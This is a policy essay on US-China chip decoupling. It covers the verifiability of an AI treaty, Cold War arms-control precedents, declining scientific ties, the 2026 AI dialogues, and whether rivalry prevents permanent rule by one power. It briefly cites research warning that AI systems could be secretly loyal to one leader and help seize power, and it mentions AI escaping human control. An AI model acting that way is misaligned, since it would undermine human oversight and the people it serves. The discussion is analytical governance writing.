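Even so, controls that rely on a shared supply chain can be evaded on a large scale. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC through front companies, years after the United States cut it off. Several ways of checking compliance would also survive decoupling. Satellites can see large data centres, inspectors can attach monitoring devices to Chinese chips as easily as to American ones, and whistleblowers can report violations wherever the chips were made. The number of older ASML machines in Chinese factories now gives a rough upper limit on how many chips they can make, but that limit will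 no longer hold if China builds its own machines.

The biggest change is that these methods mostly need China's consent. The United States can restrict Nvidia's sales on its own, but it can't send inspectors into a Chinese factory without Beijing's permission.

### Would China trust a system that American suppliers run?

China has good reason to distrust chips that send information to someone else. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing to make exported AI chips reveal their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door. Nvidia denied that it did. Whether or not the regulator believed the accusation, China seems very unlikely to accept a treaty that depends on Nvidia's honesty.

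The records would also be one-sided. Suppliers in the United States and allied countries can tell Washington how many chips China has, but nobody gives Beijing a comparable count of American chips. Such a system lets one country limit the other, but arms control requires both to accept limits and be able to check each other's compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms control with on-site inspections in 1987, even though they shared no suppliers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could in principle count chips leaving Chinese and American factories in the same way, although a chip is much easier to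 smuggle out than a missile.

Making its own chips might make China more willing to sign an AI treaty. China has long refused to join talks on limiting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and it may also resist talks on AI while the United States controls its supply of chips. If so, decoupling makes a treaty harder to verify but easier for China to accept. But every year in which China makes chips without inspections adds to the number that inspectors would have to find under a later treaty.

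Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, would rather keep the two countries' technologies connected. In a September 2026 episode, *Nathan Goes to China #3*, he warned that separate technologies could diverge until neither country could judge the other's AI capabilities, which he thought could turn competition into a cold or even a hot war. He proposed trading American chips, and perhaps some chipmaking knowledge, for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar energy and robotics. He also suggested secure computing systems that would let each side verify the other's claims without seeing its secrets, but he didn't expect them soon.

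### Cooperation between separate economies

The Cold War shows that rivals can cooperate on a common danger while trading very little. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took under two weeks in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy approved a large wheat sale to the Soviet Union that October, after the treaty.

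The ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. For the other tests, each country could mostly rely on its own instruments to detect cheating.

AI training, like an underground nuclear test, is hard to monitor from a distance. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Suppliers' records are therefore more valuable for monitoring AI than they were for nuclear tests, and losing them through decoupling may harm arms control more than we would expect from the Cold War.

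Smallpox eradication began with a Soviet proposal in 1958. The Soviet Union then gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided money, staff and the first head of the expanded campaign, Donald Henderson. But during the same years Soviet scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon. They continued after their government signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system. The two countries' public cooperation on eradication did nothing to restrain weapons work that nobody could check.

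The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a narrower danger, that of American and Soviet warships following each other so closely that some had collided. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met regularly to go over complaints. The Soviet leaders went ahead with the signing even though they were arming North Vietnam and Nixon had ordered the mining of its ports only two weeks earlier. The two governments were also negotiating more trade at the time, so this is a less clear-cut example of cooperation without economic ties.

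Other disputes often stopped talks between the superpowers. A summit in Paris collapsed in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set aside a nuclear arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

China has done the same, even though it and the United States traded more than $500 billion of goods in 2024. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had begun only the previous November, over US arms sales to Taiwan. Trade is therefore neither necessary for cooperation nor enough to protect it, though it could still help when a government is undecided.

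### Scientists who no longer work together

Scientific contact between the United States and China suffered well before the chip controls. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues used CVs and publications to compare researchers affected by US–China tensions with similar researchers who were not. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Scientists in China also cited American work much less, while American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

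In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics. Xie, Lin and colleagues reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) that more scientists of Chinese descent left the United States afterwards. In their survey of 1,304 such researchers at American universities, 61% had felt pressure to leave. An analysis for the journal Nature found that the number of researchers who listed both a Chinese and an American institution on their papers fell by more than 20% in three years. The pandemic closed borders during that period, so politics can't explain all of the fall.

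Joint AI research may have held up better. Wired found that about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from institutions in both countries in 2024 and again in 2025. That share is small, but it did not collapse after the chip controls.

The effect on AI safety research is harder to measure. Labenz concluded after two weeks of conversations in China that export controls had discouraged joint work on safety. He had promised not to name the people he met, so their accounts are hard to check. Anthropic, which supports the controls, sponsors his podcast, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

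American law makes such a chill likely. Telling a foreign citizen about a controlled technology can count as exporting it, even in a conversation inside the United States. The rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish, which covers most academic work. But some of the most useful safety findings should not be published, such as exactly how testers got a model to help design a weapon. Labenz suggests that the US government declare that the chip rules do not cover AI safety research. This would have little downside and would not send any chips to China.

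Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and researchers and found that some in both countries feared AI that escapes human control or rapidly improves itself. They looked for statements of concern, so they couldn't show how common these fears were. When they wrote, China was outside the international network of government AI safety institutes.

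Some contact continues through other routes. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two prominent Chinese academics, spoke by video to a meeting on Capitol Hill about the dangers of runaway AI. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposes a joint committee of officials and outside experts to agree on tests for dangerous behaviour and share warning signs, especially from models that companies keep secret. The committee would have to overcome the same restrictions that make researchers cautious now.

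### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI guardrails. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI that September, while Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called these the countries' first AI dialogue, but officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Those earlier talks did not become regular.

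Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the Washington summit that month would produce little agreement, and the leaders signed no formal deal on AI. They did agree to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

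An incident earlier in the year suggests why a channel might be useful. Wang Zhiyuan's article for the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) retells a CNN story that American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Wang thinks the CNN story prompted the agreement on a channel, since it broke eight days before the agreement, but neither government has connected the two.

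The channel still lacks the detail that made the 1972 naval agreement useful. Wang notes that the governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious incident. GCSP suggests a list of such incidents that includes stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by AI acting on its own and a significant loss of control, with reports due within about 72 hours. That would be far too slow for a case like the cargo ship. The channel also depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency.

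Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and this time the two governments' accounts differed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That account does not mention military AI or an agreement on AI.

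Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By comparison, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so. China has never publicly accepted the Shenzhen understanding, so it could easily disregard it.

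### Did tighter controls mean less cooperation?

If controls on technology drove out cooperation, official talks should have dried up when the controls tightened. Mostly they did not:

| Period | Controls and accusations | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| August–November 2022 | The United States restricts AI chip exports to the whole of China in October. | China suspends military and climate talks in August over Taiwan. Climate talks resume in November. |
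| October–November 2023 | The United States tightens the chip rules in October. | In November both countries sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, hold arms-control talks and agree to discuss AI. |
| July 2024 | There is no major new chip rule. | China suspends the arms-control talks over Taiwan. |
| November–December 2024 | The United States restricts AI memory chips in December. | Biden and Xi make their statement on nuclear weapons in November. |
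| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation. | The two countries hold an AI dialogue and agree on an incident channel. |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts rented computing. | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen. |

Both governments seem able to keep computing controls separate from their talks on AI. The rule on rented computing took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Treasury secretary leads the American side of the AI talks. According to Wang, the American trade representative said before the September talks that chip controls were not on the agenda.

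Official discussion of AI has increased since 2023 as controls have tightened, but the controls probably did not cause the increase. AI became much more capable over the same period, which gave both governments more reason to restrict it and to discuss it. Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails in May 2026, after the United States had loosened its rules on the H200 chip. None of these meetings produced a limit on training, a right of inspection or an agreed definition of an AI incident, and the controls may be one reason why.

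The harm is easier to see below the level of presidents. American and Chinese students and scientists have fewer ties with each other than they did a decade ago, though visa restrictions, investigations and suspicion probably did more of that damage than chip controls. China broke off official talks because of Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, but does not appear to have broken off any because of chips. Another weapons sale to Taiwan may therefore threaten the new AI channel more than another export control would.

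## Whether rivalry protects against permanent rule by one power

An authority strong enough to enforce limits on AI everywhere might also be too strong for anyone to remove. Having two self-sufficient powers makes this less likely, so permanent rule by one power is the danger that rivalry most plausibly reduces. The ruler could be a government, a company or an AI system. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential risk because it would ruin humanity's prospects even if most people survived.

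### Why totalitarian states have not lasted

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the main argument for rivalry in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of the chapter, Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

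Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese regimes changed because new leaders took over, not because the regimes worked badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were better. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping brought back markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that got out of his control. Caplan thinks new leaders often became more moderate mainly because freer and richer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system.

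A totalitarian government can keep its officials away from foreign influence, as North Korea does. But a closed country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to remove its rulers at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without anyone overtaking it, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. The gap between those two figures is less informative than it looks, because a world government could hardly exist without reducing the number of independent countries. The 25% figure is more useful. It means that even Caplan gave a single world state a 75% chance of avoiding lasting totalitarian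 rule.

His argument also depends on at least one rival being fairly free. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian blocs fight one another endlessly. Officials see nothing better abroad, and having an enemy helps keep them loyal. Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarianism was, and that the main danger would be new countries breaking away, since any of them might liberalise. If every country were a dictatorship with an independent 2% chance of liberalising in a given decade, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 98% with 190 countries, but only about 4% with two.

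AI could weaken the check further. Caplan worried about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose secret sceptics. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi argues that AI could solve it more directly, because an AI system need not age or die and people could reset it if its goals drifted. A regime run by such systems might never produce a reformer like Gorbachev. AI that did its own research could also let a closed country keep up without foreign ideas.

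### The case from European history

In 1742 David Hume wrote that nothing favoured learning more than several neighbouring, independent states "connected together by commerce and policy". The French admired Descartes' physics until other nations exposed its faults, and Newton's severest critics were foreigners. Hume thought that in China a teacher such as Confucius could gain authority over a whole empire, and that nobody dared to disagree.

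The economic historian Eric Jones developed the idea that Europe benefited from political division in *The European Miracle* (1981). Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, goes furthest, arguing that Europe's later prosperity depended above all on no empire like Rome's ever returning. Division let people with new ideas seek support from more than one ruler, as Columbus did when he went to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. It also let dissenters leave. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, well over 100,000 French Protestants fled, many of them skilled craftsmen, and rival states took them in. A Cato Institute review of Scheidel's book adds that traders could choose between routes, which lowered tolls. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not "vote with their feet" under a single world government.

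But division also brought terrible wars. Scheidel himself told Stanford News (2019) that the centuries after Rome were full of conflict and suffering. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands. The world might not recover from a nuclear war the way Europe recovered from its earlier wars.

Political division also can't have been enough by itself to cause Europe's rapid development. *The Great Escape* (Turchin 2020) dates that development from around 1500, about a thousand years after the western Roman empire fell. India and south-east Asia were politically divided for long periods without an industrial revolution. China under the Song dynasty made great advances in gunpowder weapons, navigation and paper money, although the Song had powerful rivals to the north. Europe is only one case, and its development has many possible causes, including coal, colonies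 and universities, so the historical argument is suggestive at best.

Having several possible patrons also helps harmful projects, as the unilateralist's curse implies. Columbus's voyages led to catastrophe for the people of the Americas. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites European ocean travel as an invention that destroyed civilisations elsewhere.

### Technologies that a divided world might not survive

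The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless people take extraordinary precautions. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If anyone could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, a few people in every country would probably have used them to destroy cities.

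Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at controlling dangerous behaviour. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today, governments can't reliably stop every individual from behaving dangerously, nothing can reliably make governments cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

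How much rivalry matters depends on the kind of black ball:

- **A weapon that almost anyone can make.** Every country would have to watch its people closely, and one country's refusal could endanger all the others.
- **A technology that rewards powerful states for doing great harm.** An example is a nuclear first strike that would leave the attacker unharmed. Each state would fear that the other was about to strike.
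- **Damage that builds up from many small actions.** Global warming would be like this if it were several times worse than it is. Each country would have a reason to let others bear the cost of stopping it.
- **A hidden danger.** Everyone thinks the technology is safe and is wrong. A united world would go ahead too.

Rivalry does the most harm in the second case. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would destroy all life, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They might still have gone ahead with the test because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. A government that suspects its AI is unsafe but fears its rival more is in much the same position.

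Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not say whether the world should create stronger global government. He accepts that a pernicious ideology might end political progress for good if it captured a world government. Caplan guesses that a world state would have a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If lasting tyranny and devastation were equally bad, such a state would have to reduce the chance of devastation by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. But Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, so many people would want a larger reduction.

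Less drastic options would deal with some black balls but not all of them. Bostrom's argument requires governments to cooperate reliably when vital interests are at stake, which they might do by treaty. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could make mass surveillance unnecessary.

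### Whether competition leaves people in control

Rivalry could prevent one power from ruling the world and still leave people with a future they don't want. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided this should happen. The United States and China might similarly hand more and more decisions to AI because each fears the other will gain an advantage by doing so.

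Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a defensive advantage so large that a country could safely ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then:

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are also missing. Someone who gives each safeguard a 30% chance should put the probability that competition decides the outcome at 0.7³, or about 34%, at least, if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Assadi offers no estimate and leaves open how bad such a future would be. Citing Caplan, he warns that a world government created to prevent it could become a tyranny, and he thinks cooperation between countries may be more promising.

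Decoupling might help a little with defence, because a country that makes its own chips and medicines can ignore some kinds of foreign pressure. But it can't ignore a rival's missiles or cyberattacks, so it would probably feel much of the same need to compete.

### What decoupling adds to rivalry

The United States and China would be rivals even if they shared all their technology, but one might then be able to cut off the other's access to it. American cloud companies can already cut off Chinese customers. If a government, company or AI system in one country tried to take over the world, a second country with its own chips and models would be better placed to resist. Chinese self-reliance is an advantage against this particular risk, though it may make Taiwan less safe and an AI treaty harder to verify.

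Strict controls, however, are sometimes meant to keep the United States ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

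Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, but he feared that it would decay later, when no free country remained outside it. A democratic coalition would be a much better ruler than a dictatorship, but it could decay in the same way if nobody could challenge it. Supporters of controls can reply that Chinese dominance would be worse. That is a good reason to stop China from getting far ahead, but a weaker reason to seek the largest possible American lead.

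Decoupling can also remove the contact that makes rivalry useful. The rival states Hume described traded and read one another's books, and the disillusioned officials Caplan described had seen life abroad. Fewer Chinese students now go to American universities. Losing this contact may matter less for China than it did for the Soviet Union, because Caplan thinks that people in an authoritarian country with reasonable living standards are only mildly discouraged by what they see elsewhere. Even so, the best way to prevent permanent rule by one power is probably to keep chips and models separate while leaving travel and publishing open. Chip controls are compatible with this, but visa restrictions are not, because they limit travel.

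### Power within each country

Fear of a rival can also concentrate power at home. In 1946 the US government took a monopoly on nuclear materials and made most information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The president still has sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Caplan has argued that war helps dictators justify repression, as a reader recalls in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*.

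Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI systems could replace those people and be loyal, perhaps secretly, to a single leader. A race between the United States and China would give each government a reason to put its best AI into one secret project, where fewer people could notice or stop a plot to seize power.

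Rivalry has sometimes pushed a government to treat its own people better. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation was helping Soviet propaganda. But this pressure worked because people in other countries could see how Americans lived, and because Washington wanted their support.

A foreign rival can do little about a coup in a nuclear-armed country without risking war. Rivalry therefore protects better against one government ruling the world than against separate tyrannies in the United States and China, which would resemble the rival totalitarian states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

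### How fast AI could improve without upsetting the balance

Whether two roughly equal powers can stay that way depends heavily on whether AI progress is steady or keeps accelerating. Suppose one country is always four months ahead. If AI capability doubles every year, that country's AI is always about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose instead that the rival's first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up AI research:

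| Time from now | Leader's advantage, steady progress | Leader's advantage, accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.26 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 18 months | 1.26 times | 3 times |
| 19 months | 1.26 times | 5 times |

The lead stays at four months, but it gives the leader a far larger advantage as progress accelerates. Real progress could not accelerate like this for long, because chips and electricity would run short and experiments would take time. The balance between the two countries depends on whether those limits take effect before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

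Whether rivalry protects against permanent rule by one power also depends on how quickly the follower can copy the leader. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. AI models can be copied through distillation or theft, which supports his view. But a country with a stolen model still needs chips to run it. Strict chip controls might give the United States twelve times as much computing power as China in 2027, which would let it run many more copies. Chip controls therefore weaken one of Caplan's main reasons for confidence.

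Finally, an advantage in AI has to become economic or military power, which could take years if it requires new factories and weapons. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. The 95% figure looks too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same multiple would take a country from 15% to about 75%.

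Even a power with 95% of the world economy might not be able to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Assadi points out that a coalition with the other 5% could exert significant leverage if it had nuclear weapons. China could therefore fall far behind in AI and remain independent, unless the United States found a reliable way to block or destroy Chinese missiles. AI might help the United States find one, and a much poorer China would struggle to build enough new missiles to overcome it.
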